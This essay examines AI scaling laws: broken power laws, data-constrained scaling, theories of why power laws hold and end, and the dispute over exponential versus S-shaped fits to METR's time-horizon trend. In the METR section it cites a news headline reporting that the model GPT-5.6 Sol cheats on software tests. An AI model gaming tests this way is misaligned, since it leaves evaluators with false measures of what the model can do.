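A power law cannot represent a break. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can, borrowing a shape that astrophysicists already used:

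$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\,B_1(x)\,B_2(x)\cdots B_n(x)$$

Here $y$ is the measure of performance, such as loss or error rate, and $x$ is whatever researchers are scaling, such as compute or data. The constant $a$ is the limit that $y$ approaches. The next part, $b\,x^{-c_0}$, is an ordinary power law with slope $c_0$ on logarithmic axes. If there are no breaks ($n = 0$), the formula is a power law with a floor.

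Each break adds one factor to the product, with three constants of its own:

$$B_i(x) = \big[1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\big]^{-f_i c_i}$$

The break sits at $x = d_i$. Well below that point, the factor is close to 1 and has little effect. Well above it, the factor behaves like $(x/d_i)^{-c_i}$, which adds $c_i$ to the steepness of the decline. A positive $c_i$ makes the curve fall faster, and a negative one makes it flatten or, if large enough in magnitude, rise. The last constant, $f_i$, sets how gradual the change is, with small values giving a sharp corner and large values a wide bend.

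Whether a break gives any warning depends on $f_i$. At a given $x$, the share of the change in slope that has already taken place is

$$\frac{(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}}{1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}}$$

Suppose the data run up to half the scale at which the break occurs. With $f_i = 1$, a third of the change in slope has happened by then, and careful measurements could detect it. With $f_i = 0.2$, 3% of the change has happened, and with $f_i = 0.1$, 0.1%, which no realistic experiment would detect. All three curves may end up with the same slope after the break.

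Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that a broken power law with enough breaks can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. They tested how well it predicted results at larger scales that they had left out of the fitting, and compared it with four alternatives, including a plain power law and a power law with a floor. The broken power law gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the runner-up.

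These figures are shares of wins, and some of the margins were tiny. Extrapolating a power law with a floor already predicted the loss of the five language models in the comparison to within about 0.2%, which left very little room for improvement. Breaks matter more for tasks where performance changes abruptly.

### Adding four-digit numbers

One such task shows how little the points before a break can reveal. Caballero and colleagues trained a very small Transformer to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. Because performance varies from run to run, they averaged more than a thousand runs at each size. The curve has a sharp break at around 415 examples, after which performance improves much faster.

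The broken power law predicted the rest of the curve accurately only if the points used for fitting included some from runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the size at which the break occurs. To test whether noise was to blame, the researchers repeated the fit on noiseless points generated from the fitted formula, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs. Accurate extrapolation still required points from runs with at least 415 examples, which is practically at the break.

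This is the weak objection in experimental form, and under very favourable conditions. The forecaster had noiseless data, knew the right family of curves, and still could not predict a sharp break from the points before it. (In this case the break was an improvement. The mathematics is the same if the slope changes for the worse.)

The researchers limit their conclusions to sufficiently sharp breaks. They know of no way to extrapolate past such a break if it lies far enough beyond the data. If it lies well inside the data, the points before it may be useless for predicting what follows, and the researchers suggest that a forecaster might drop them. A longer series therefore doesn't always help, because older points help reveal a bend only if they belong to the same stretch of the curve.

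Smoother breaks are easier to predict because part of the change appears early. The paper also describes cases in which extrapolation was accurate even though the data included only one point beyond the last break. One point cannot determine the slope of a line, so the points before the break must have supplied the rest of the information. To benefit from this, a forecaster would have to know which kind of break lies ahead, and the points before a sharp break do not show that.

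The formula also does not identify what causes a break. A fit might place one at $10^{25}$ FLOP without showing whether text, hardware or the training method was responsible.

### Repeating data on purpose

Researchers can look for a cause by creating the suspected shortage themselves. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues did this for text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Earlier scaling studies had assumed an unlimited supply of new text, so their formulas could not predict what happens when developers run out and have to train on the same text repeatedly.

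The researchers trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters. In one set of experiments they fixed the model size and the total number of tokens processed, and varied only how many of those tokens were new rather than repeated. Each smaller collection of text was a subset of the larger ones, so any increase in loss came from the repetition and not from differences in the kind of text.

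A few repetitions turned out to be nearly free. The 8.7-billion-parameter model finished with a loss only 0.5% higher when it read 44 billion tokens four times than when it read 178 billion different tokens once. To describe the whole pattern, the researchers replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number,

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass. The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and their experiments put it at about 15. The table shows what this implies.

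| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of new text | Value compared with reading only new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × $U$ | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 × $U$ | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 × $U$ | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 × $U$ | 37% |
| No limit | 16 × $U$ | approaches zero |

This formula includes both a limit and its cause, the repetition of text. It predicts that training on the same text any number of times will lower loss no further than a single pass over 16 times as much new text. A developer who knows how much text is available can calculate where the returns from repetition will fade. An ordinary scaling law fitted to single-pass runs would have shown a straight line throughout.

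Muennighoff and colleagues also tested the formula by training two models, each with a budget of $9.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and 25 billion unique tokens. One was the size the Chinchilla formula gave. The other was the size the new formula gave, with 27% fewer parameters, and was trained for more passes over the data. The smaller model had the lower loss.

The formula is too optimistic when text is repeated many times, though. Some models, such as those trained for 44 passes over their text, began to get worse partway through training, and the formula has no term for that decline. The researchers left it out because they expected better safeguards against memorising the training text to prevent it. They had not shown this, and the last rows of the table depend on it.

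A shortage of text also need not stop progress at once, but it can make further gains require much more compute. In experiments with only 100 million unique tokens, larger models trained for more passes cut the loss by more than half compared with the model that would be best for a single pass. They used 20 to 60 times more parameters and passes, and about 7,000 times more compute. Computer code can also partly substitute for the missing text. Mixing it into the training data could double the effective amount of data, even for tasks that involved only ordinary language.

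$R^*$ can also vary with the training method. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies the same framework to diffusion models, which restore a corrupted version of a whole text instead of predicting one token after another. The diffusion models performed better when data were scarce. The amount of data may matter too. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), a study of training over several passes, cites theoretical work on a much simpler kind of model in which larger datasets can usefully be repeated more times. The limit of 16 times the unique text therefore applies to one training method at the scales tested, and a different method could change it.

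The experiment still provided far more than extrapolation alone could. It identified a condition, measured what happens as that condition fails, and found some ways to relax it. But someone had to suspect a shortage of text before running it. The same approach would work for other conditions that researchers can vary in a laboratory, but not for ones they have not thought of. The experiment also doesn't show when text will run short, which depends on how much remains and how fast developers use it.

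### From loss to benchmark scores

The evidence so far mostly concerns loss. Results on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, are much less orderly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined results from two earlier projects to see whether benchmark performance follows a predictable curve as loss improves. They concluded that "more often than not" it does not, even when the training text and the text used to measure loss stay the same.

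A lower loss did not always bring a better score. On some tasks performance got worse before it got better, or the reverse. On others it showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. Changing the training text, the text used to measure loss, or the task could change the relationship between loss and performance, so a regular curve in one set-up did not guarantee one in another.

Smooth progress can easily produce sudden jumps in benchmark scores. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, all of which must be right, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 35%. The benchmark score would stay near zero for a while and then jump, even though the underlying skill had improved steadily. This cannot explain tasks with no trend, or those on which larger models do worse.

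Scaling laws have also had clear successes. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate images and trained them further to classify photographs. The classification error kept falling as a power law of model size, even at sizes where the image-generation loss was close to its floor. The classification results were more predictable and more encouraging than the loss curve would have suggested.

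Caballero and colleagues also had some success with language tasks. They took published scores for eight sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, fitted their formula to the seven smaller ones and predicted the scores of the largest, which was more than ten times bigger than any of the others. This worked on tasks where scores varied little between training runs. On many other tasks, scores varied so much that the researchers judged seven points far too few. Some of the apparent disorder in benchmark scores may therefore be noise, which more runs would reduce, but few developers can afford to train their largest models several times.

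Lourie, Hu and Cho caution that they may have missed biases the two projects share. They also caution that their finding is about current practice and doesn't show that benchmark performance is unpredictable in principle, since better ways of measuring and fitting could make more tasks predictable. Still, the finding means that a forecaster who starts from a reliable law for loss and assumes that abilities will follow cannot claim the same reliability for the result.

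Combined measures may be steadier than single benchmarks. If performance jumps on different tasks at different scales, the average can rise smoothly, which might partly explain why capability trends look so regular. That regularity would then depend on a steady supply of tasks on which performance has yet to jump, and could end when the tests run out of them.

The 2025 paper's advice for single tasks is to establish that scaling is predictable on the task before relying on it. That requires testing models of several sizes, and a clean result is weaker evidence than it seems if the next model will be much larger. In the addition experiment, the points below 415 examples would have passed such a check.

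## Theories of why scaling laws hold, and when each says they should end

Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas almost regardless of what its molecules are. Physicists found this law by experiment and later derived it from the motion of molecules. The derivation assumes that molecules take up no room and do not attract one another, which shows why the law will fail in dense or cold gases. Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a similar theory of neural networks that might explain both the scaling laws and their limits.

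Researchers have since proposed quite a few theories of why scaling laws hold. The main ones treat a network as filling in a smooth surface, collecting separate skills, recovering hidden features of its data, or packing many features into too little space. Such a theory is useful to a forecaster if it derives the power law from something that could run out, and if someone can measure how much of it there is.

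### Filling in a smooth surface

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent of a scaling law reflects the dimension of the data. Suppose the right answer varies smoothly with the input, so that a network can estimate it at a new point from training examples nearby. The inputs may consist of thousands of numbers but vary in only $d$ independent ways. If $T$ examples are spread over such a surface, the typical distance between neighbours is

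$$s \propto T^{-1/d}$$

Halving that distance takes $2^d$ times as many examples, so progress is slow. If the network joins neighbouring examples with flat patches, its error between them grows as $s^2$ and its squared error as $s^4$, so the loss above the floor falls as $T^{-4/d}$. Other ways of filling the gaps would replace the 4 with another number. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) do not specify that number when they describe the argument in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*.

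Kaplan and colleagues had mentioned a similar idea, that the exponent might very roughly be the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data. If the exponent is 4 divided by the number of dimensions, their data exponent of 0.095 would mean that text has about 42 dimensions. The two sets of Chinchilla constants, which come from a formula with a floor, would mean 14 and 11. The theory is consistent with any of these numbers, so testing it on text requires a separate measurement of the dimension.

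A smooth surface has no smallest detail, so more examples always help, and the argument gives no reason for the power law to end before the loss reaches its floor. The slope can change if one input grows more slowly than the rest. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues studied models that grow while their data stay fixed. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) summarises their finding that the part of the loss due to model size then shrinks in inverse proportion to the model's width, whatever the structure of the data. The loss levels off because there is too little data.

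Smoothness could also fail at fine scales. It is already a doubtful assumption for text, since changing one digit in a sum changes the right answer. The theory does not give the scale at which roughness would start to matter.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

Marcus Hutter published a model in 2021 in which a learner picks up separate pieces of knowledge, some needed far more often than others. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied this idea to language models. They assume that predicting text requires many indivisible facts and skills, that a network either has one of these or lacks it, and that it learns the most useful ones first. They also assume that text calls on the skill ranked $k$ with a frequency

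$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If a token costs $a$ nats when the model has the skill for it and $b$ when it does not, a model with the first $n$ skills has the loss

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The sum is the share of tokens that need a skill the model lacks. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the size of the model, and the loss follows a power law in parameters with exponent $\alpha$.

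For example, let $\alpha$ be 0.5, $a$ be 1 nat and $b$ be 6 nats. The table compares an infinite list of skills with one that stops after 1,000. The skills on the shorter list keep the same frequencies, but the tokens that would have needed rarer skills are unpredictable, and their loss stays at 6 nats.

| Skills the model has room for | Tokens needing a skill it lacks (endless list) | Loss, endless list | Loss, list of 1,000 |
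|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 7.6% | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 1.01 | 1.12 |

The two curves are identical up to 1,000 skills. Over that range, each tenfold increase in room for skills cuts the part of the loss above 1 nat to just under a third of its previous value, so anyone who fitted a power law with a floor would put the floor at 1 nat. With the finite list, the loss stops falling at 1.12 nats, and until then it slows only as much as the power law does.

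This doesn't depend on rare tokens being unpredictable. If a list of $K$ skills covered all the text, the loss would be

$$L_n \approx a + c\,(n^{-\alpha} - K^{-\alpha})$$

The last term is a constant, so the curve is again an ordinary power law, and a fit to its early part would again give a floor below the level where the loss stops falling. A real network would not learn skills in strict order, so its loss would level off somewhat less abruptly.

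Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on a task built to satisfy their assumptions. The task had 500 puzzles, and in each one the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string added up to an odd or an even number. The frequencies of the puzzles fell as a power law. Small networks learned individual puzzles suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but the experiment did not test whether it produces the scaling law for text.

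The evidence from text is mixed. In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, the six smaller models studied gave an exponent of 0.083, but the seventh and largest fell off the trend. At that exponent, a model with the million most common skills would still lack the skill for about 30% of tokens. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes, so if the theory is right, most predictions draw on several skills at once, whereas the simple derivation assumes only one. To find the skills automatically, the researchers also grouped tokens by how each would adjust the model's parameters in training. The group sizes roughly followed a power law with a compatible exponent, a result they call tentative.

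The model also predicts the exponent for data, which can be checked against published scaling laws. If a network must see a skill some fixed number of times to learn it, $D$ examples teach it about $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ skills, so the exponent for data should be $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which is always smaller than $\alpha$, the exponent for parameters. For Kaplan and colleagues' laws, the predicted exponent is 0.071, but they measured 0.095. For the 2022 Chinchilla constants it is 0.25, reasonably close to the fitted 0.28, but for the 2024 constants it is 0.26, well below the fitted 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually predicts too small an exponent for training steps as well. It offers a variant in which the exponents for steps and parameters are equal, but does not claim that this variant fully describes scaling either.

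### Running out of hidden features

Maloney and colleagues deliberately made the end of the power law part of their model. They generate each data point from $M$ hidden features whose strengths fall as a power law, and the right answer depends on all of them. A simple network receives $N$ random mixtures of these features and learns from $T$ examples by linear regression. This is much simpler than a language model, but it lets them calculate the expected loss. With suitable safeguards against overfitting, the loss while $N$ and $T$ are both below $M$ is approximately

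$$L \propto \left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{T}\right)^{\alpha} - \frac{1}{M^{\alpha}}$$

When $M$ is very large, this reproduces the power laws and bottlenecks that Kaplan and colleagues observed. Each new example provides information about one more hidden feature, and representing that feature takes one more parameter.

In this theory, the scaling law ends once the network and its training set both exceed $M$, the number of hidden features, because there is nothing left to learn and the loss is zero. In simulations with 1,000 hidden features and a network larger than that, the loss dropped abruptly as the number of examples reached 1,000.

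If the training answers contain random errors, the loss does not vanish beyond $M$ but falls in proportion to $1/T$, whatever the earlier exponent was. This is a slowdown if the earlier exponent was above 1, but it would be a speed-up for language, where the published exponents are well below 1. Maloney and colleagues suggest that such a change of slope could be a sign that a model had reached $M$, if nothing else explains why it happens at that scale. They add that the result requires the errors to be independent across examples, and they were not sure that this holds for models that generate text.

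They also found that the slope contains no information about $M$. They measured the dimension that the surface theory uses in their artificial data by tracking how quickly the distance between neighbours shrinks as examples accumulate. It changed when they changed $\alpha$ but not when they changed $M$. Someone could therefore measure the dimension of text perfectly and predict the exponent from it without learning where the power law ends.

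Text may not have a fixed $M$. When the researchers passed images described by 784 numbers through a nonlinear layer, the power law in feature strengths continued well past 784 as they added images. A nonlinear network can therefore keep extracting useful features from the same inputs. The large hidden space represents this ability mathematically in their paper and in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (2024), which solves a closely related model under more general training conditions. If deep networks can extend the list of features almost without limit, $M$ may be too large to matter in practice.

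### Packing features into too few dimensions

Liu and colleagues start from the limited space a language model has for representing tokens and concepts. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width, $m$. Typical widths are a few thousand, but there are more than 50,000 different tokens and presumably many more concepts. Networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates others.

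Geometry limits how small the interference can be. If a model stores $\nu$ features of equal length in $m$ dimensions, the largest squared overlap between two of them is at least

$$\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)} \approx \frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{\nu}$$

When there are far more features than dimensions, this is close to $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the interference and the loss it causes. Liu and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct artificial data, using a training setting to control how many features each network stored. When a network stored only the most common features, its loss depended on how often the others occurred, as in the skills theory. Networks that stored all the features with overlaps had a loss that fell with width with an exponent close to 1. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies, though not when a few features were vastly more common than others.

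This theory is the boldest of the four because it predicts the exponent for width, which should be 1, instead of fitting it. Across four families of open language models, the exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows with width $m$ as $m^{2.52}$, so an exponent of 1 for width implies 0.40 for parameters, compared with a fitted 0.35 ± 0.02. Both results are close to the predicted values but differ from them by more than the stated error.

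The theory has two weaknesses. First, developers usually increase width and depth together, so the data don't isolate the effect of width. Second, when Kaplan and colleagues did vary the shape of models of similar size, one with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. If interference alone determined the loss, the wider model should have been clearly better. Liu and colleagues expect processing in the layers to add a separate loss of similar size, which would presumably offset what a model with so few layers gained from width, but they don't have a formula for it.

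*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that the measurements inside language models concern the final layer, which turns representations into predictions, and do not identify what drives the loss throughout the network. As a more direct test, it proposes changing the width or the feature statistics and checking whether interference predicts how the loss responds.

Liu and colleagues think this kind of scaling is reaching its limits because widening a model is an inefficient way to reduce interference. Halving the interference takes twice the width, which with Chinchilla's proportions means nearly six times the parameters. They also note that developers seem to have added mainly depth between about 70 billion and 700 billion parameters, so they expect the loss from processing to become important in that range. They therefore predict the scale at which the slope will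 change, but not whether it will become steeper or shallower.

The bound on overlaps also implies a more distant end to the scaling law, when the width equals the number of features and interference disappears. If the features were 50,000 tokens, a model with a width of 5,000 would have to be ten times wider to reach that point. If they are concepts, the required width depends on how many concepts text contains.

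### Attempts at a single theory

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) generalise the skills theory in *Effective Frontiers*. They assume an endless list of patterns whose frequencies fall as a power law, and a frontier that separates the patterns a model has learned from those it hasn't. Parameters, data and training steps each limit how far the frontier can advance, and the tightest limit determines the loss.

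If the frequencies fall as $k^{-1.5}$ and the theory's other constants take standard values, the loss above the floor has an exponent of 0.5 when parameters are scarce, 0.33 when data are scarce and 0.17 when training steps are scarce. Doubling the scarce resource then cuts that loss by 29%, 21% or 11%, respectively. A developer who ran short of data would therefore see the curve become shallower without any change in the nature of text or of the model. In this theory the list of patterns is endless, so the exponent can change when a different resource becomes scarce, but the power law never ends.

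In experiments on an artificial task with 1,000 tokens, the frontier moved much as the theory predicts. For real language models, Zou and colleagues point to the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws, which they interpret as two regimes, one limited by training steps and the other by data. Porian and colleagues had already traced that disagreement largely to experimental errors, which weakens this support for the theory.

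Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, trace the exponent to redundancy in the data. They break the data into independent directions of variation and ask how quickly the strengths of those directions fall. Their exponent for data is

$$\frac{2s}{2s + 1/\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that the strengths fall faster and $s$ measures how smooth the function to be learned is. (The preprint states the strengths as $i^{-1/\beta}$, but the formula follows only if they fall as $i^{-\beta}$, so this is probably a slip.) When a dataset mixes several domains, the one whose strengths fall most slowly determines the exponent. Adding a new kind of data could therefore make the curve shallower, and removing redundancy could make it steeper. The directions of variation are again endless, so the theory has changes of slope but no stop.

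In both theories, developers can influence the exponent. Zou and colleagues suggest improving it by pruning rare patterns from the data or changing the order of training. A forecaster who assumes the exponent is fixed could therefore be too pessimistic as easily as too optimistic.

### One exponent, several endings

In the 2022 Chinchilla formula, the exponent for parameters is about 0.34. The table shows how each of the four main theories would explain it.

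| Theory | What an exponent of 0.34 implies | What would set the end |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth surface | about 12 dimensions | the scale at which smoothness fails |
| Separate skills | frequencies falling as $k^{-1.34}$ | the number of skills |
| Hidden features | strengths falling as $i^{-1.34}$ | the number of hidden features |
| Superposition | nothing to adjust, since it predicts 0.40 | the cost of width, or the number of features |

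Three of the theories have a free parameter that researchers can set to match the exponent, so a match is only weak evidence for one over another. Power laws are also easy to produce. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives one without assuming any, by treating learning as crossing a series of barriers. The time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, and if high barriers are exponentially rarer than low ones, the waiting times follow a power law. Zhao argues more generally that several incompatible idealisations may fit the same observed pattern in deep learning.

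The exponent that the theories try to explain is also unsettled. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues report an exponent of 0.083, close to the value Kaplan and colleagues got from a formula without a floor. Liu and colleagues fit Pythia and three other model families together, using a formula with a floor. Their exponent for width corresponds to about 0.36 for parameters if the models have Chinchilla's proportions. The skills theory concerns the loss above the floor, so a fit that leaves out the floor may not measure the theory's exponent.

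Better fits would not necessarily help predict where a scaling law ends. In the theories with a finite number of skills or features, that number only adds a constant to the curve, which fitting cannot separate from the floor. Even perfect data from before the end would therefore be compatible with both a nearly exhausted supply of skills or features and an endless one.

### Why nobody has counted the features

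Maloney and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it would be "extremely interesting" to know the size of the hidden space for natural data such as images or text. None of the later theories discussed here gives a figure, and the two unifying theories assume the list is endless.

Researchers have not agreed on which unit to count. Liu and colleagues use tokens as a simple substitute for features, Michaud and colleagues use groups of tokens that affect a model's parameters in similar ways, and Maloney and colleagues use independent directions of variation. The counts could differ by many orders of magnitude for the same text. If most predictions depend on several skills, it is also unclear how to separate one skill from another.

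Even with an agreed unit, the end of the list would be hard to find, because the items there are the rarest. In the toy example with $\alpha = 0.5$, the millionth skill appears about once in 2.6 billion tokens. Someone surveying text would need several times that many tokens to detect it, and still more to show that nothing lies beyond it. In this model, a network needs about as much text to learn the skill as the surveyor needs to detect it, so the survey would reach the end of the list only at about the same time as training. There is also no obvious place to stop counting, because when strengths fall as a power law, no gap separates informative features from noise.

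Theory therefore provides something the curve lacks, which is several specific accounts of what could run out. Some of them imply a visible sign, such as a slope that changes to exactly 1, or returns that differ between adding width and adding depth. Experimenters can test those accounts by changing how often skills appear in training data, or by changing only a model's width. But researchers do not yet have good grounds for choosing between the accounts, and they cannot calculate the scale at which a real language model would reach the end. Physicists can calculate the pressure at which a gas will depart from the ideal law because they can estimate the size of a molecule by other means. No one yet has a comparable measurement for text, so forecasters can use these theories to diagnose a break in a scaling law after it appears, but not to predict when it will come.

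## Trends in frontier capabilities: the dispute over exponential and S-shaped fits

Theories of scaling laws propose things that could run out, but capability trends have no such theory behind them. People who doubt that these trends will last therefore mostly argue about their shape, asking whether an S-curve would fit the data as well as an exponential. Most of this argument is about METR's time horizons, because forecasters rely on them heavily. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, has described them as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

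### METR's series as it now stands

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought that growth might have sped up in 2024. Later data support a speed-up. In early 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, adding long ones and removing some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update, puts growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold a year (doubling every 7.6 months) before 2024.

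The table gives METR's estimates for some well-known models. The first four come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last two from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
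| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | on METR's tracker from May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | evaluated in June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours |

(GPT-5 is a little below METR's January estimate, presumably because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March.)

From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon doubled about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it doubled every three and a half months, or every two to five months given the interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate. During the earlier period, the horizon was mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for an AI. The acceleration is therefore probably sharper when measured by difficulty than it looks on the chart.

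METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on one or two successful attempts, or on an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It remains untested whether the strongest people attempted the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could mean that the true doubling time is different.

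### An inflection point in June 2025

A logistic curve fitted to this series has an inflection point, and the dispute is about its date. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that it has already passed. They say that Kwa and colleagues, in Appendix D.1 of the 2025 paper, place the inflection point of an S-shaped fit far in the future but give no figures that would rule out an earlier one.

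Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit has its inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. The frontier horizon at that date was between about 110 minutes, for o3, and 137 minutes, for GPT-5 on METR's older tasks. Doubling that range puts the ceiling at around four hours, plus or minus one.

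They also offer an explanation for the shape, in a second model with two parts:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the horizon and $d$ is the release date. Base ability, $b$, comes from training on text and from ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning ability, $r$, comes from training a model to reason before it answers, and it counts only for models with that training. Each follows its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this reading, base ability began to flatten because scaling had become too expensive, and reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024, kept the total rising. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

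### Multiplying S-curves

The paper proves a theorem about a simplified case, in which $k$ S-curves $\sigma$, each rising from 0 to 1, are multiplied together and their inflection points are a fixed time $\alpha$ apart:

$$f(x) = \sigma(x-\alpha)\,\sigma(x-2\alpha)\cdots\sigma(x-k\alpha)$$

Before the first inflection point all the factors are in their exponential phase, and $f$ grows like $e^{kx}$. After the last one, $f$ is somewhere between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. Between the two,

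$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

The growth rate in this middle stretch is $k - x/\alpha$, which is roughly the number of S-curves that have yet to flatten. Ge and colleagues describe this as exponential growth with a decaying base. With five S-curves, a doubling time of 7 months becomes about 9 months after the first one flattens, then 12, 18 and 35 months as the next three do. The product keeps growing until the last S-curve flattens, and over a short stretch it can look exponential. But its growth rate falls throughout, and a long data series with modest errors would show the decline.

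METR's line has bent upwards since 2024. The two-part model can bend this way because of the 1 inside its brackets, which the theorem leaves out. While reasoning is weak, the bracket stays close to 1 and adds no growth, but it starts to add growth once reasoning improves rapidly.

New techniques of this kind can take over from one another. Suppose each one eventually multiplies the horizon by eight, and a new one starts to take effect every 21 months. The horizon then doubles every seven months on average while techniques keep arriving, and stops growing once the last one has had its full effect. The data points before growth stops are the same whether or not another technique is coming.

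This lets the critics name a condition that would end the exponential, which they often don't do. It would end if breakthroughs stopped. Ge and colleagues think curve fitting can't settle whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely, and that only knowledge of the field can. They also grant that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, so METR's extrapolation could be a fair bet that they will continue.

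### How good the fit is

The table gives the paper's errors in minutes, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error. The middle column matters most because the fits had different objectives.

| Formula | What the fit minimised or maximised | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | error in minutes | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | likelihood of the agents' results on tasks | 14 minutes |
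| METR's exponential | error in the logarithm of the horizon | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | likelihood of the agents' results on tasks | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | likelihood of the agents' results on tasks | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has the lowest error in minutes, which is what it was fitted to minimize. That measure also gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes counts about 2,000 times as much as predicting 20 seconds for GPT-2 instead of the actual 2. The fit therefore mostly describes 2024 and 2025, when the horizon in minutes rose roughly in a straight line, and the five years of earlier doublings hardly affect it. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, METR's straight line has an $R^2$ of 0.98.

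The last row shows that the ranking reveals little about shape. A two-part model made of exponentials includes METR's plain exponential as a limiting case, reached as the contribution of reasoning shrinks towards zero, so its best fit to the horizons cannot be worse than the plain exponential's. Its error in the table is three times as large, which means the table does not measure how well each shape can fit the horizons.

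Ge and colleagues are open about most of this. They measured every error on the points used for fitting, and their formulas have more adjustable constants than the exponential (three for the single S-curve and six for the two-part model, against two). They call the comparison unfair because the fits had different aims. They also say that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that they are only showing how fragile the exponential forecast is, not offering a rigorous forecast themselves.

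Another weakness of the two-part model is that its parts are hard to tell apart. Nearly all the AI models in the dataset from late 2024 onwards have reasoning training, so from then on the data show only the product of the two abilities. The fit places the inflection point of base ability in November 2024, just when base ability can no longer be seen separately. It places the inflection point for reasoning more than six months after the last model in the dataset, and the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about a bend that far ahead.

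### What the next models did

In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR had already given Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older tasks, which is near or above the ceiling of the fitted curve. But the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR, admitted to having "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

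The next results came from the new tasks, which changed the scale. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours with no change to the model, so the fitted ceiling would be five or six hours on the new scale. Opus 4.6's time horizon was twice that, but the lower end of its interval is 5 hours. Mythos Preview's, at 16 hours or more, is nearly three times the ceiling, but METR considers its measurements unreliable in that range.

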